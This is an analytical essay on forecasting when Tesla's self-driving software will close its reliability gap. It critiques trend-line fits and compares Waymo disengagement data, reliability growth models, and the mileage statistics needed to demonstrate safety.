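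With these weights, the last point makes up half of the fit and the last two make up three quarters. Roth dates those two about four months apart, and the figure nearly doubles between them, mostly because he switched from a single build, 14.2.2.5, to the whole of version 14. Repeating his calculation with fewer points shows how much the date depends on them:

| Latest point included | Doubling time | Year the line reaches 48,000 miles |
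|---|---|---|
| 13.2.9 (four points) | 1.7 years | 2036 |
| 14.2.2.5 (five points) | 1.2 years | 2033 |
| All of v14 (six points) | 0.97 years | 2031 |

Someone using the same method before v14 came out would have forecast 2036. Two more data points moved the forecast five years earlier. Weighting all six points equally gives 2032.

Some of the dates on Roth's time axis are also wrong. He places 13.2.9 in mid-2024, but version 13.2 was still Tesla's latest software in January 2025, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025). He places 12.6.4 in mid-2023, a year before the v12.5 builds, although it came after them. Moving 13.2.9 to early 2025 and 12.6.4 to late 2024 makes the line a little steeper and the crossing a few months earlier, so these mistakes matter less than the choice of the last point.

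Roth gives 2030 to 2033 as his 90% range. He also writes that the interval around the line is about two orders of magnitude wide by 2032, which is too wide for that range. The formula in his code puts the upper end of the interval at only 17 times the lower end at the start of 2032. If the interval does span two orders of magnitude, the fleet could be going anywhere from about 10,000 to a million miles between critical interventions by then, and the range of dates for reaching the target widens to roughly 2029 to 2036. This wider range is more believable for a line with two parameters fitted to six points, but it still covers only the scatter around the line. It doesn't account for the chance that progress stops following a line or that 48,000 miles is the wrong target.

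At Roth's pace, each further tenfold increase in miles per intervention takes 3.2 years. The table starts from 1,950 miles in early 2026 and shows when a car would reach three proposed targets.

| Miles required | Doubling every 0.97 years | Every 1.2 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 500,000 | 2034 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 1 million | 2035 | 2037 | 2044 |

In the last two rows, every critical intervention counts as a crash. If only one in ten would have been a crash, the dates there would be 3.2 years earlier at Roth's pace and 6.6 years earlier at the slowest pace.

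### What has to stay the same

The line assumes that reliability improves at a constant rate, but the tracker's figures don't seem to fit that assumption. Builds 11.4.4 and 12.6.4 have almost the same figure, so a whole major version brought no gain on this measure, while the next two major versions brought a ninefold gain. Progress that comes in steps can still average out to a line over a long period, but six points cover too few steps to give a reliable average.

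The cars, drivers and roads also have to stay comparable. From v13 on, the newest software ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, as Hetzner notes, so part of the rise since v12 may come from better hardware. Tesla can make that switch only once per generation of computer, but extending the line assumes that its effect will repeat every year. Even if the software didn't change, more city driving would lower miles per intervention, and drivers who trusted the system more would raise it.

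The measure may also change, because version 14.3.2 added a structured way for drivers to record why they disengaged, which could alter how volunteers classify their takeovers. The figure also becomes noisier as the cars improve. In the tracker's v14 data, 76% of the records for individual testers already contain no critical disengagement. If the software becomes ten times better and the volunteers drive the same distance, they will record a tenth as many events, and Roth's weighting will give the most influence to the least certain figure.

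Roth also applies the national slope to individual states, which gives 2030 for Texas, 2033 for California and 2035 for Oregon. These dates conflict with his expectation that FSD will cross the threshold everywhere it runs at the same time because one network drives on all roads. Nevada comes first, in 2027, because Roth starts from the 21,363 miles that volunteers drove there without a critical disengagement. Starting from the 95% lower bound of about 7,100 miles moves Nevada to 2029. Because Roth uses the same slope for every state, these dates can't show whether FSD improves as quickly in hard places as in easy ones.

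### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a reason why a straight line might be roughly right in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called progress in self-driving a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. Each nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, which closes the gap by one order of magnitude.

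On v14.3, 99.0% of logged drives had no critical disengagement, which is two nines. With drives of about 18 miles, Roth's target corresponds to 99.96%, or 3.4 nines, and a million miles to 4.7. If *k* is the number of nines and *L* the length of a drive, then

*M* = *L* × 10^*k*

Suppose each nine takes *w* units of work and a company does *e* units a year. It then gains *e*/*w* nines a year. If both numbers stay constant, *k* rises steadily and *M* grows exponentially, as in Roth's fit. Karpathy's rule is only that *w* is constant. A company that doubles its effort gets its next nine in half the time, and one that runs short of money may never get it. To predict when a company will reach a given number of nines, we also need to forecast its effort, which includes computing power and data as well as engineers.

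Karpathy estimated that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, though he wasn't sure of the number. That is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years, faster than Roth's one every 3.2 years. At Karpathy's pace, the remaining 1.4 nines to Roth's target would take roughly two and a half to three and a half years.

The idea that each nine takes the same amount of work is one experienced engineer's impression, and later nines could well be harder. If the next nine takes 3.2 years and each one after that takes twice as much work as the one before, then with constant effort Tesla would reach 48,000 miles about a year later than on Roth's line, and a million miles around 2045 instead of 2035. The tracker's data can't yet be used to distinguish these two projections, because they are identical until the next nine is done.

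One reason to expect each further nine of reliability to be harder to reach is that failures become scarce. At its daily mileage in spring 2026, Tesla's fleet produces about 15,000 critical interventions a day for engineers to learn from. At the same mileage, it would produce 600 a day if interventions were 48,000 miles apart, and 29 if they were a million miles apart. Tesla would still have far more examples than a company with a small test fleet, but they would be more varied, and fixing one would help with fewer of the others.

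Karpathy's experience also shows that a good demonstration is little help in predicting when unsupervised driving will arrive. He recalled thinking the technology was very close after a perfect ride in a Waymo prototype around 2014. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public six years later, in one part of the Phoenix area.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2025 Musk shared tracker data showing that highway miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 on the v12.5 builds to 724 on v13.2. He wrote, "This is what exponential improvement looks like". Two points can't establish an exponential trend, because a straight line or a single jump would also fit them. The rise had taken about half a year, and if the figure had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have passed 50,000 miles by January 2026. Instead it soon slipped to 624. The data for v14.3, in spring 2026,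 imply about 7,300 miles, which is ten times the figure Musk praised but a small fraction of the exponential projection.

Much of the original jump also came from Tesla replacing its hand-written highway code with a neural network at the end of September 2024, partway through the v12.5 series. Hetzner reports that the improvement looks much more linear if the comparison starts after that change. In city driving, which had switched to a neural network earlier, the figure rose only from 21 to 40 miles over the same versions.

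A year later, in January 2026, Musk based his forecast of readiness on the amount of data instead. He said safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. Electrek reports that he had previously put the threshold at 6 billion miles. The fleet had driven a little over 7 billion miles by January and passed 10 billion in May. Customers' cars still needed a supervisor at that point, and Musk had moved unsupervised driving for them to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

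It is easy to predict when a fleet will reach a certain mileage, but hard to predict how much those miles will improve reliability, and Musk didn't say how the two are related. While the fleet's total mileage grew by about 40%, the tracker's figure rose by only 7% from v14.2 to v14.3. That doesn't prove the extra data is useless, because Tesla may not yet have trained a model on it, and most of it may repeat situations the network already handles. But it does show that total mileage isn't a reliable measure of progress.

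Waymo has the longest public record of this kind. The figures below come from its reports to California, where it tested with safety drivers.

| Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | About 8,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

Waymo's miles per disengagement grew by 75% a year from 2017 to 2020, doubling every 15 months. Extending that trend in early 2021 would have given a forecast of about 490,000 miles per disengagement in 2025. According to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, Waymo reported 174 disengagements in 3.35 million miles that year, or one every 19,000 miles or so, which would have made the forecast about 25 times too high. From 2017 to 2025, growth averaged 17% a year, a doubling every four and a half years.

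In the state's data, the distance per disengagement fell by 42% from 2020 to 2023, or about 17% a year. For 2023, The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) gives 3,669,962 miles with a safety driver and 212 disengagements, 191 initiated by the drivers and 21 by the system.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, cite the same state reports but describe a steady rise to about 60,000 miles per disengagement in 2023, at 19% a year. Their table lists 7.1 million miles and 119 disengagements for that year, and neither matches the figures above. Their own figures double in three years, which is 26% a year, not 19%. A forecast based on their table would start from more than three times the miles per disengagement that Waymo reported and have the trend in the wrong direction.

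Waymo's average miles per intervention fell in 2021, but its software probably didn't get worse. IDTechEx, a market research firm, notes that Waymo nearly quadrupled its test miles that year and did much more of its testing in San Francisco, and it suspects that the dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians caused the drop. The average also lost its easiest miles over time, because the reports stopped counting miles in an area once Waymo could drive them without a person and charge for rides there. A forecaster who waited for the average to pass its 2020 peak would have missed the start of driverless rides in San Francisco.

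Tesla's tracker covers customers across North America, so a move to one difficult city would distort it less. A similar distortion could still occur if Tesla let customers drive unsupervised on highways first. Those miles would produce no interventions to log, and the remaining supervised miles would be mostly on harder roads.

### If v15 is 25 times better

If v15 brings the 25-fold gain Tesla claims, it would close Roth's 24.6-fold gap at once, about four years ahead of his line. The line gives about 2,700 miles for late November 2026, while v15 would be at nearly 49,000, or 18 times as many. All six points in the fit are within a factor of 1.8 of the line, so a result that far above it would mean the trend had broken rather than sped up a little. The 2031 date would then be useless, and so would any new date from a line drawn through v15, because nobody would know whether to expect another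 such jump.

To confirm the claim, volunteers would have to see the improvement using the same definition of a critical disengagement that they used for v14. The improvement would also have to hold up among drivers outside the early-access group, which produced the v14.1 spike. Faisal reports that Tesla planned a wider release for December, so the figures from early 2027 will be better evidence than those from the first weeks.

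The result for city streets matters most, because Roth's target of 30,000 miles comes from city driving. A 25-fold improvement on v14.3's city figure would bring v15 to about 21,000 miles, short of that target. The same improvement would raise California's figure from 345 miles to about 8,600. So v15 could achieve the full improvement Tesla claims and meet Roth's target on average, but miss it in cities and in California, where most of Waymo's comparison data come from.

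### Models of how faults get fixed

Engineers have long used software reliability growth models to forecast failures in programs that are still being repaired. These models assume that a program contains faults that each cause failures at random times. When a failure occurs, the developers try to fix the fault that caused it, so the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. A model fitted to the past gaps predicts the next gap.

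The models differ in how quickly they expect the gaps to grow. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the program starts with a limited number of faults, and the failure rate after *x* miles is

λ(*x*) = *ab*e^(−*bx*)

where *a* is the expected number of failures the faults will ever cause and *b* is how quickly testing uncovers them. The distance between failures, 1/λ, grows exponentially with miles driven. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that later fixes help less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Its failure rate is

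λ(*x*) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θ*x*)

where λ₀ is the initial rate and θ sets how quickly the fixes lose their effect. Now 1/λ = 1/λ₀ + θ*x*, so the distance between failures grows only in proportion to the miles driven. A fleet could still see exponential growth over time under this model, but only by driving exponentially more miles.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried models of this kind on 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing in California. Because Waymo had reported monthly totals, the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered. After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next one using only the data up to that point.

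The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Goel-Okumoto tended to be optimistic, while Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the actual gaps between disengagements are shorter than the distance within which it gave a 30% chance of a disengagement. Correcting each model for its past bias brought most of the predictions together. The researchers' best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, that corresponds to an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles, a range that includes the 11,017 miles Waymo reported for 2018.

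The method therefore described Waymo's reliability at the time quite well. But no model fitted to those 51 months could have foreseen the fall in 2021. Zhao and colleagues wouldn't rely on such a forecast for safety, because the latest software change may depart from the trend, even by making failures much more common, and the model can't reflect this until the next failure. They recommend the models for planning tests, where a wrong forecast wastes time and money. In their 2020 follow-up, they add that moving to different roads or traffic can change the failure rate in the same way.

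Roth's fit has the same weakness, and he had far less data to check it with. Zhao's group could compare hundreds of predictions with what happened next and correct the models. Roth has six points, and forecasts based on the first four and the first five were each too low for the next point. Two misses in the same direction suggest that progress has been speeding up, but they are too few to base a correction on.

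### Will a larger computer bring a jump?

Some people expect the next big improvement to come from a more powerful computer in the car. Tesla's current one, AI4 (also called HW4), has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the neural network it can run, however much data Tesla trains the network on. The next one, AI5, is supposed to have about nine times as much memory. They think the slow progress so far is weak evidence about Tesla's approach, because nobody has yet seen what a much larger network can do in its cars.

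Skeptics reply that Tesla could test whether a larger network is enough without waiting for mass production. It could put far more expensive computers into a few test cars or robotaxis, and it presumably already has early AI5 units. If the larger network worked, Tesla would have a strong reason to demonstrate it. Skeptics also expect a tenfold increase in computing power to bring less than a tenfold improvement, while unsupervised driving may require a hundredfold improvement or more. Optimists answer that Tesla wouldn't want to spend effort on a special model for cars it can't sell at scale. That might explain why there has been no public demonstration, but a private experiment would cost little compared with the decisions that depend on it.

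Tesla's AI4 computer hadn't reached its limit with v13, since v14 went four to five times as far between critical disengagements on the same hardware. V15 still runs on AI4, but its network has about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), up from about 1 billion, according to the Chinese-language article *盼了好久的FSD V15，真有25倍安全那么神吗？* (底盘研究组, 2026). At one byte each, those parameters take up 10 of AI4's 16 gigabytes of memory. Tesla evidently had room for a much larger network than v14's, but it can't make another tenfold increase without new hardware or much stronger compression.

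This makes v15 a partial test of what AI5 could bring. If ten times the parameters produce 25 times the reliability, and the same relationship holds for nine times the memory, AI5 would improve reliability by a further factor of about 22. If volunteers find v15 only three times as reliable as v14, the same calculation gives AI5 a factor of about 2.9, or roughly a year and a half of progress at Roth's pace. The test is imperfect because Tesla also trained part of the new network on millions of internet videos, which may account for much of any gain. A larger network also takes longer to compute each decision unless the processor speeds up too, so memory alone doesn't determine how large a network a car can use.

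If the jump depends on hardware, no single date will apply to all Teslas. 底盘研究组 reports that cars with the older HW3 computer can't run v15 and for now stay on a reduced version of v14. The same could happen to AI4 cars once Tesla designs its networks for AI5.

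## How many miles would it take to show that the gap is closed?

If v15 or a later version closes the gap, Tesla will need driving data to show it, and rarer failures take more miles to measure.

### The rule of three

If failures follow a Poisson distribution, as in the estimates from the tracker's data, and happen on average once every *M* miles, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

*P*(0) = e^(−*n*/*M*)

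To show with 95% confidence that a car averages at least *M* miles between failures, it has to drive about 3*M* miles without one. The probability that a car averaging *M* miles between failures drives *n* miles without one is e^(−*n*/*M*), which falls to 5% when *n*/*M* = ln 20 = 2.996, or about three. Equivalently, *n* failure-free miles show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per mile. This is the rule of three, which also gave the lower bound for Nevada.

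The multiplier rises to 4.74 after one failure, 6.30 after two and 17.0 after ten. Each value is the Poisson mean at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

| Miles between failures to show | Test miles with no failures | With one failure | With ten failures | To show that a car 20% better than the target beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 144,000 | 228,000 | 814,000 | 2.6 million |
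| 500,000 | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 8.5 million | 27 million |
| 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 17 million | 54 million |
| 100 million | 300 million | 474 million | 1.7 billion | 5.4 billion |

The last column is much larger because a car that is only slightly better than human drivers will have nearly as many failures as they do, and it takes a long time to show that the difference isn't luck. If the car's failure rate is a fraction *r* of the target rate, the distance is roughly

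*n* = *M* × *r* × (1.645 / (1 − *r*))²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence. For *r* = 0.8 this is 54*M*. A car that fails half as often as the target allows needs only five or six times *M*, so large improvements are much easier to demonstrate than small ones.

The volunteers who log their drives for the tracker could realistically log enough miles only for the top row. They logged 40,000 miles on v13.2.9 in 2025. To show that a version meets Roth's target, they would need 3.6 times as many miles with no critical interventions.

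### RAND's 275 million miles

The argument became widely known through *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They started from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report that RAND found cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

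RAND estimates that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that self-driving cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers would cause 54 deaths over that distance, and the safer cars would cause about 43. The safer cars would have only about an even chance of passing the test, because their count would exceed 43 about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles.

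Waymo's fleet has since reached the smaller figure, 275 million miles. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was averaging 3.9 million a week, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). At that pace it passed 275 million in early July and would have reached about 360 million by early December. But 275 million miles are enough only if no death counts against the fleet. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

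If every fatal crash involving the fleet's cars counts, regardless of who caused it, the human benchmark is one such crash per 59 million miles, and the fleet needs to drive only 177 million miles without one to show that the gap is closed.

Tesla's robotaxis are much further away. In their best week by late October, they drove 558,000 driverless miles, according to Lambert. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that these may include supervised miles. Even if none were supervised, the total would be less than 4% of RAND's smaller figure.

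### 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents"

Tesla's mileage is large enough to test whether the gap is closed for less severe crashes. On July 22, 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

The Live in the Future blog post *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* compares Tesla's record with that of human drivers on city streets, who have 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 360,000, according to a Waymo study. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, and they would have a 35% chance, e^(−1.06), of matching Tesla's record of none. Tesla would need 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show that its cars injure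 people less often than human drivers do.

One injury crash would raise the requirement to 1.7 million miles, but the miles already driven would still count toward it. Live in the Future is therefore too strict when it says that a single incident "resets the clock".

According to Dow (2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3. Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of that month. The table repeats the calculation for both distances and for several possible meanings of "notable".

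| Meaning of "notable" | Human miles per event | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Chance of none in 2 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including unreported | 141,000 | 7% | Under 0.001% |
| Police-reported crash, city streets | 206,000 | 16% | 0.006% |
| Injury crash, city streets | 360,000 | 35% | 0.4% |
| Major collision, as Tesla defines it | 660,000 | 56% | 5% |
| Death | 100 million | 99.6% | 98% |

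A clean record wouldn't have been significant under any of these definitions at 380,000 miles, but it would have been significant under all of them except death at 2 million. By then, however, Tesla had reported 24 driverless crashes to NHTSA, including one in which someone went to the hospital.

If "notable" means any crash, the robotaxis did worse than human drivers, who would have been in about 14 over the same distance. At the human rate, the chance of 24 or more is only about 1%. If it means an injury crash, the robotaxis did better, with one where human drivers would have had between five and six. The chance of one or none at the human rate is 2.5%. So the same 2 million miles can support opposite conclusions. (The robotaxis' count can also include light contacts that human drivers rarely report.)

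Tesla hasn't published its definition of "notable", as Live in the Future points out, though Elluswamy said that any reports involved others hitting its stationary cars. By Motorhead's count, there were about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so at least six had probably happened before his statement, and Tesla considered none of them notable. Dow objects that government documents already listed at least 17 incidents by May, but most of those happened with a safety monitor aboard. A fair test needs a definition published in advance, because a company that chooses one after seeing its crashes can nearly always make the count zero.

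The favorable result for injuries also depends on the benchmark. Tesla's service areas in several cities have been limited to quieter neighborhoods. If human drivers there have injury crashes at half the benchmark rate, they would average about 2.8 in 2 million miles. They would then have a 23% chance of having one or none, so a count that low would no longer be good evidence that the robotaxis are safer.

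Tesla gave more specific figures in October, in its first robotaxi safety report. According to an automatically generated summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the fleet had driven about 3.1 million miles by October 18 with no injuries and no airbag deployments. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over that distance. At those rates, the chance of having none would be about 0.01% for injury crashes and 2% for airbag deployments. However, the report of no injuries conflicts with the hospitalization in the NHTSA data, unless Tesla defines injuries or driverless miles differently.

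### Using what we know before the test

The 95% in the rule of three means that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. It isn't the chance that a car that passes is good enough, which also depends on how likely the car was to be good before the test.

Bayesian inference takes this into account, but it usually requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify all those probabilities for a new car, and they can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

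If nobody has died during testing, that prior contains just two possibilities. Either the car only just meets its engineering goal, a death rate of *ε*, or it is slightly worse than the limit *p* that it has to meet. If *θ* is the assessor's initial confidence in the goal, then after *n* miles without a death the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

*c* = *θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*))

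In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the limit is the human death rate, the goal is a hundredth of that rate, and before any driving the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal, which is odds of nine to one. Over 69 million miles, a car at the goal has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, while a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. Driving that far without a death is about 2.1 times as likely for the car at the goal, so it raises the odds to 19 to one, or 95% confidence. The car therefore needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

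An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, one who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, close to RAND's figure, and one who is already 95% confident needs none. Much of the argument is therefore about how to justify the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify without verifying a neural network. A company whose car relies on one large network for nearly everything would find it harder to justify 90% confidence.

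The method is also very sensitive to a death. In the same example, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is so large under this method because the assessor has specified only that the good car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. Under the least favorable prior, the good car is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car is the bad one.

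### How many failures should a test allow?

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good cars. If the requirement is an average of *M* miles between failures, a car that averages 2*M* has only a 22% chance of completing 3*M* miles without one. If the tester instead allows up to 12 failures in 19.4*M* miles, a car that averages exactly *M* still has only a 5% chance of passing, but one that averages 2*M* has about an 82% chance. For a requirement of a million miles, the longer test takes 19.4 million miles instead of 3 million.

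Reliability engineers plan such tests by weighing two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance that a car that passes isn't reliable enough, and the producer's risk is the chance that a car that fails is reliable enough. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) planned tests using Waymo's disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Assuming 210 miles of driving a day, they treated a car as unacceptable to the public if it disengaged more than once every 13,100 miles. The maker of a car that went at least 16,200 miles between disengagements could fairly object if it failed the test. They kept the consumer's risk at or below 8.6% and looked for the best plan for each number of failures allowed.

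| Failures allowed | Test miles | Chance of passing | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 42,000 | 25% | 31% |
| 10 | 144,000 | 64% | 18% |
| 15 | 203,000 | 71% | 14% |
| 21 | 273,000 | 76% | 10% |
| 50 | 595,000 | Over 90% | Under 2% |

(The distance in the top row assumes 200 vehicle-days, the shortest test they considered. Their text gives 20, which appears to be a misprint.)

The public is protected about equally in every row. A maker that drives more miles lowers the risk that a good car fails the test. A regulator could therefore set the consumer's risk and let each company decide how long a test to pay for.

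These plans are short partly because they rely on Waymo's earlier record. A car with 21 disengagements in 273,000 miles passes, even though its rate of one every 13,000 miles is slightly worse than the public's limit, because the earlier data suggest that the car is probably better than its test result. A company with a new system and no such record would have to drive about 397,000 miles with 21 disengagements to show with 95% confidence that its car meets the limit.

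Zheng and colleagues also count disengagements, which are far more common than crashes. If we scale the 21-failure plan up to a limit of 500,000 miles between crashes, it takes about 10 million miles of driving. For a limit of 100 million miles between deaths, it takes about 2 billion.

### New software and old miles

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but companies keep changing the software while they collect miles. Tesla went from v14.1 to v15 in just over a year. If each version has its own failure rate, miles driven on an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

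Zhao and colleagues extend their example to a company that replaces version A of its system with version B. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

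That last figure is more than twice what version A needed from scratch, even though A's clean record should count in B's favor. B needs more miles because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has only 80% confidence that B is no worse than A. If the engineers can make the same case for B as they did for A, they should use it. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a car that moves to a new city, where the roads change instead of the software.

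Frequent updates therefore limit what a fleet can show about any one version. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lambert. If one version drove all of those miles without a given kind of failure, the rule of three would show that it averages at least 17 million miles between such failures. That is plenty for police-reported crashes but well short of the distance human drivers average between deaths. At the pace of their best week, Tesla's robotaxis would drive about 7 million miles in a quarter, enough to show at least 2.4 million miles between failures if none occurred. Any claim about deaths has to rely on miles from older versions and on an argument that the new one is no worse.

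A fatal crash makes this even harder. Zhao and colleagues note that the company would probably have to redesign the car afterward, which could make the data on deaths obsolete just when people most want to use it.

### What 29 million supervised miles a day can show

At their April 2026 pace of 29 million miles a day, Tesla's customers would cover 144,000 miles in seven minutes, 300 million in ten days and RAND's 5 billion in less than six months. If the whole fleet ran v15 and averaged 50,000 miles between critical interventions, it would have about 580 critical interventions a day. That would be enough for Tesla to measure the rate to within about 8% in one day, before the next update made the result out of date.

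However, a human is supervising all of those miles. To estimate how often the car would crash by itself, Tesla would still need to know *p*, the share of critical interventions that prevented a crash, and it can't learn *p* by driving more supervised miles.

Suppose Tesla replays 1,000 interventions in simulation, as Waymo did with its own, and ten end in a crash. Then *p*, the share of interventions that prevented a crash, is about 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. At 50,000 miles per critical intervention, the system would drive between 2.7 million and 10 million miles per crash without a driver, not counting the crashes that drivers fail to prevent. Even the lower figure is well above a million miles, but the simulation could be wrong. To check it, Tesla would have to compare the prediction with crashes in unsupervised cars.

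## Do limited service areas and remote helpers make the gap smaller?

The reliability gap is how far a single system is from driving on all roads without human help. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, but their task is easier because the company chooses the roads and its staff can help a car remotely.

### Leaving out the hard roads

If most failures happen on a small share of roads, a company can go much farther between failures by avoiding those roads. Let *m* be the share of miles on the roads it leaves out and *f* the share of failures that happen there. On the remaining roads, the distance between failures is

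*M*_restricted = *M* × (1 − *m*) / (1 − *f*)

If 90% of failures happen on 10% of the miles, excluding those roads from the service area keeps 90% of the miles and only 10% of the failures. The car would then go nine times as far between failures with the same software. Software improvements would take about three years to produce the same gain at the pace of Roth's trend line.

| Miles left out | Failures on those miles | Gain in miles per failure |
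|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None |
| 10% | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 90% | 9 times |
| 10% | 99% | 90 times |
| 42% (all city streets, FSD v14.3) | 86% | 4.2 times |

The last row follows from the tracker's city figure and the road mix in Tesla's reports. Robotaxi companies can't use that gain, because their passengers mostly want to travel within cities. They have to find the easier streets inside a city instead, and the tracker's data isn't detailed enough to identify them.

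Excluding the hardest 10% of miles from a service area can rule out far more than 10% of trips. If those miles were scattered at random, only 35% of ten-mile trips would avoid them all. In practice they are probably clustered, in a downtown or around an airport, so a company loses fewer trips but may lose the most popular ones.

Limiting cars to easy roads also raises the standard they have to meet, because people crash less there too. Waymo reports that human drivers on the streets where it operates have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company that moved its cars from San Francisco to Phoenix should therefore have to meet a standard about 3.4 times as strict. The human rates for crashes that set off an airbag differ by a factor of only 1.5, so part of the difference in injury crashes may come from how the two places record injuries. If a restriction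 cuts a car's failures ninefold and human crashes threefold, the reliability gap shrinks only threefold.

### What the state figures show

Roth's regional data are the best public evidence on how unevenly FSD's failures are spread. He lists 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 1,897 in Washington DC, 1,711 in Ontario, 1,476 in Virginia, 638 in North Carolina, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. Eight other states and provinces had no critical disengagements. If the values he gives for those eight are the miles that volunteers logged there, they add up to about 99,500 miles, which should have produced about 51 critical disengagements at the overall v14 rate.

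As with Nevada alone, that is too many to be luck, but the reason could be patient drivers rather than easy roads. David Moss, who lives in Washington State, drove farther in each of his two record streaks than the state's total of 11,879 clean miles.

The low end of the list is weaker evidence. If Oregon's figure of 80 miles comes from a single event, the 95% interval runs from 14 to about 3,200 miles, which includes the national average. California's figure is more convincing because three events would be enough to put it below the average by more than chance would explain, and the state has so many Teslas that it probably had at least that many events.

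Tesla has opened its driverless service in places that do well on Roth's list. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the robotaxis run without monitors in the Texas cities of Austin, Dallas and Houston and the Florida cities of Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Florida is one of the eight places with no critical disengagements. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still needs a monitor in each car, which James attributes to California's permit rules rather than the cars' performance there.

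Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than human drivers' does. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. Once a system is good enough, it may be almost as safe in hard cities as in easy ones, and a company would then gain little by avoiding the hard ones.

### What remote helpers do

Remote staff can help a driverless car in three ways. They can answer a question, such as whether a road is closed or whether a passenger has left the car. They can propose a path, such as one around a double-parked truck, and the car checks it against its sensor data before following it. Or they can steer, brake and accelerate the car themselves over a video link.

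Most companies say they limit remote help to questions and proposals. Aurora told US Senator Edward Markey that it designed its driverless trucks so that nobody can steer or brake them remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If no remote specialist answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

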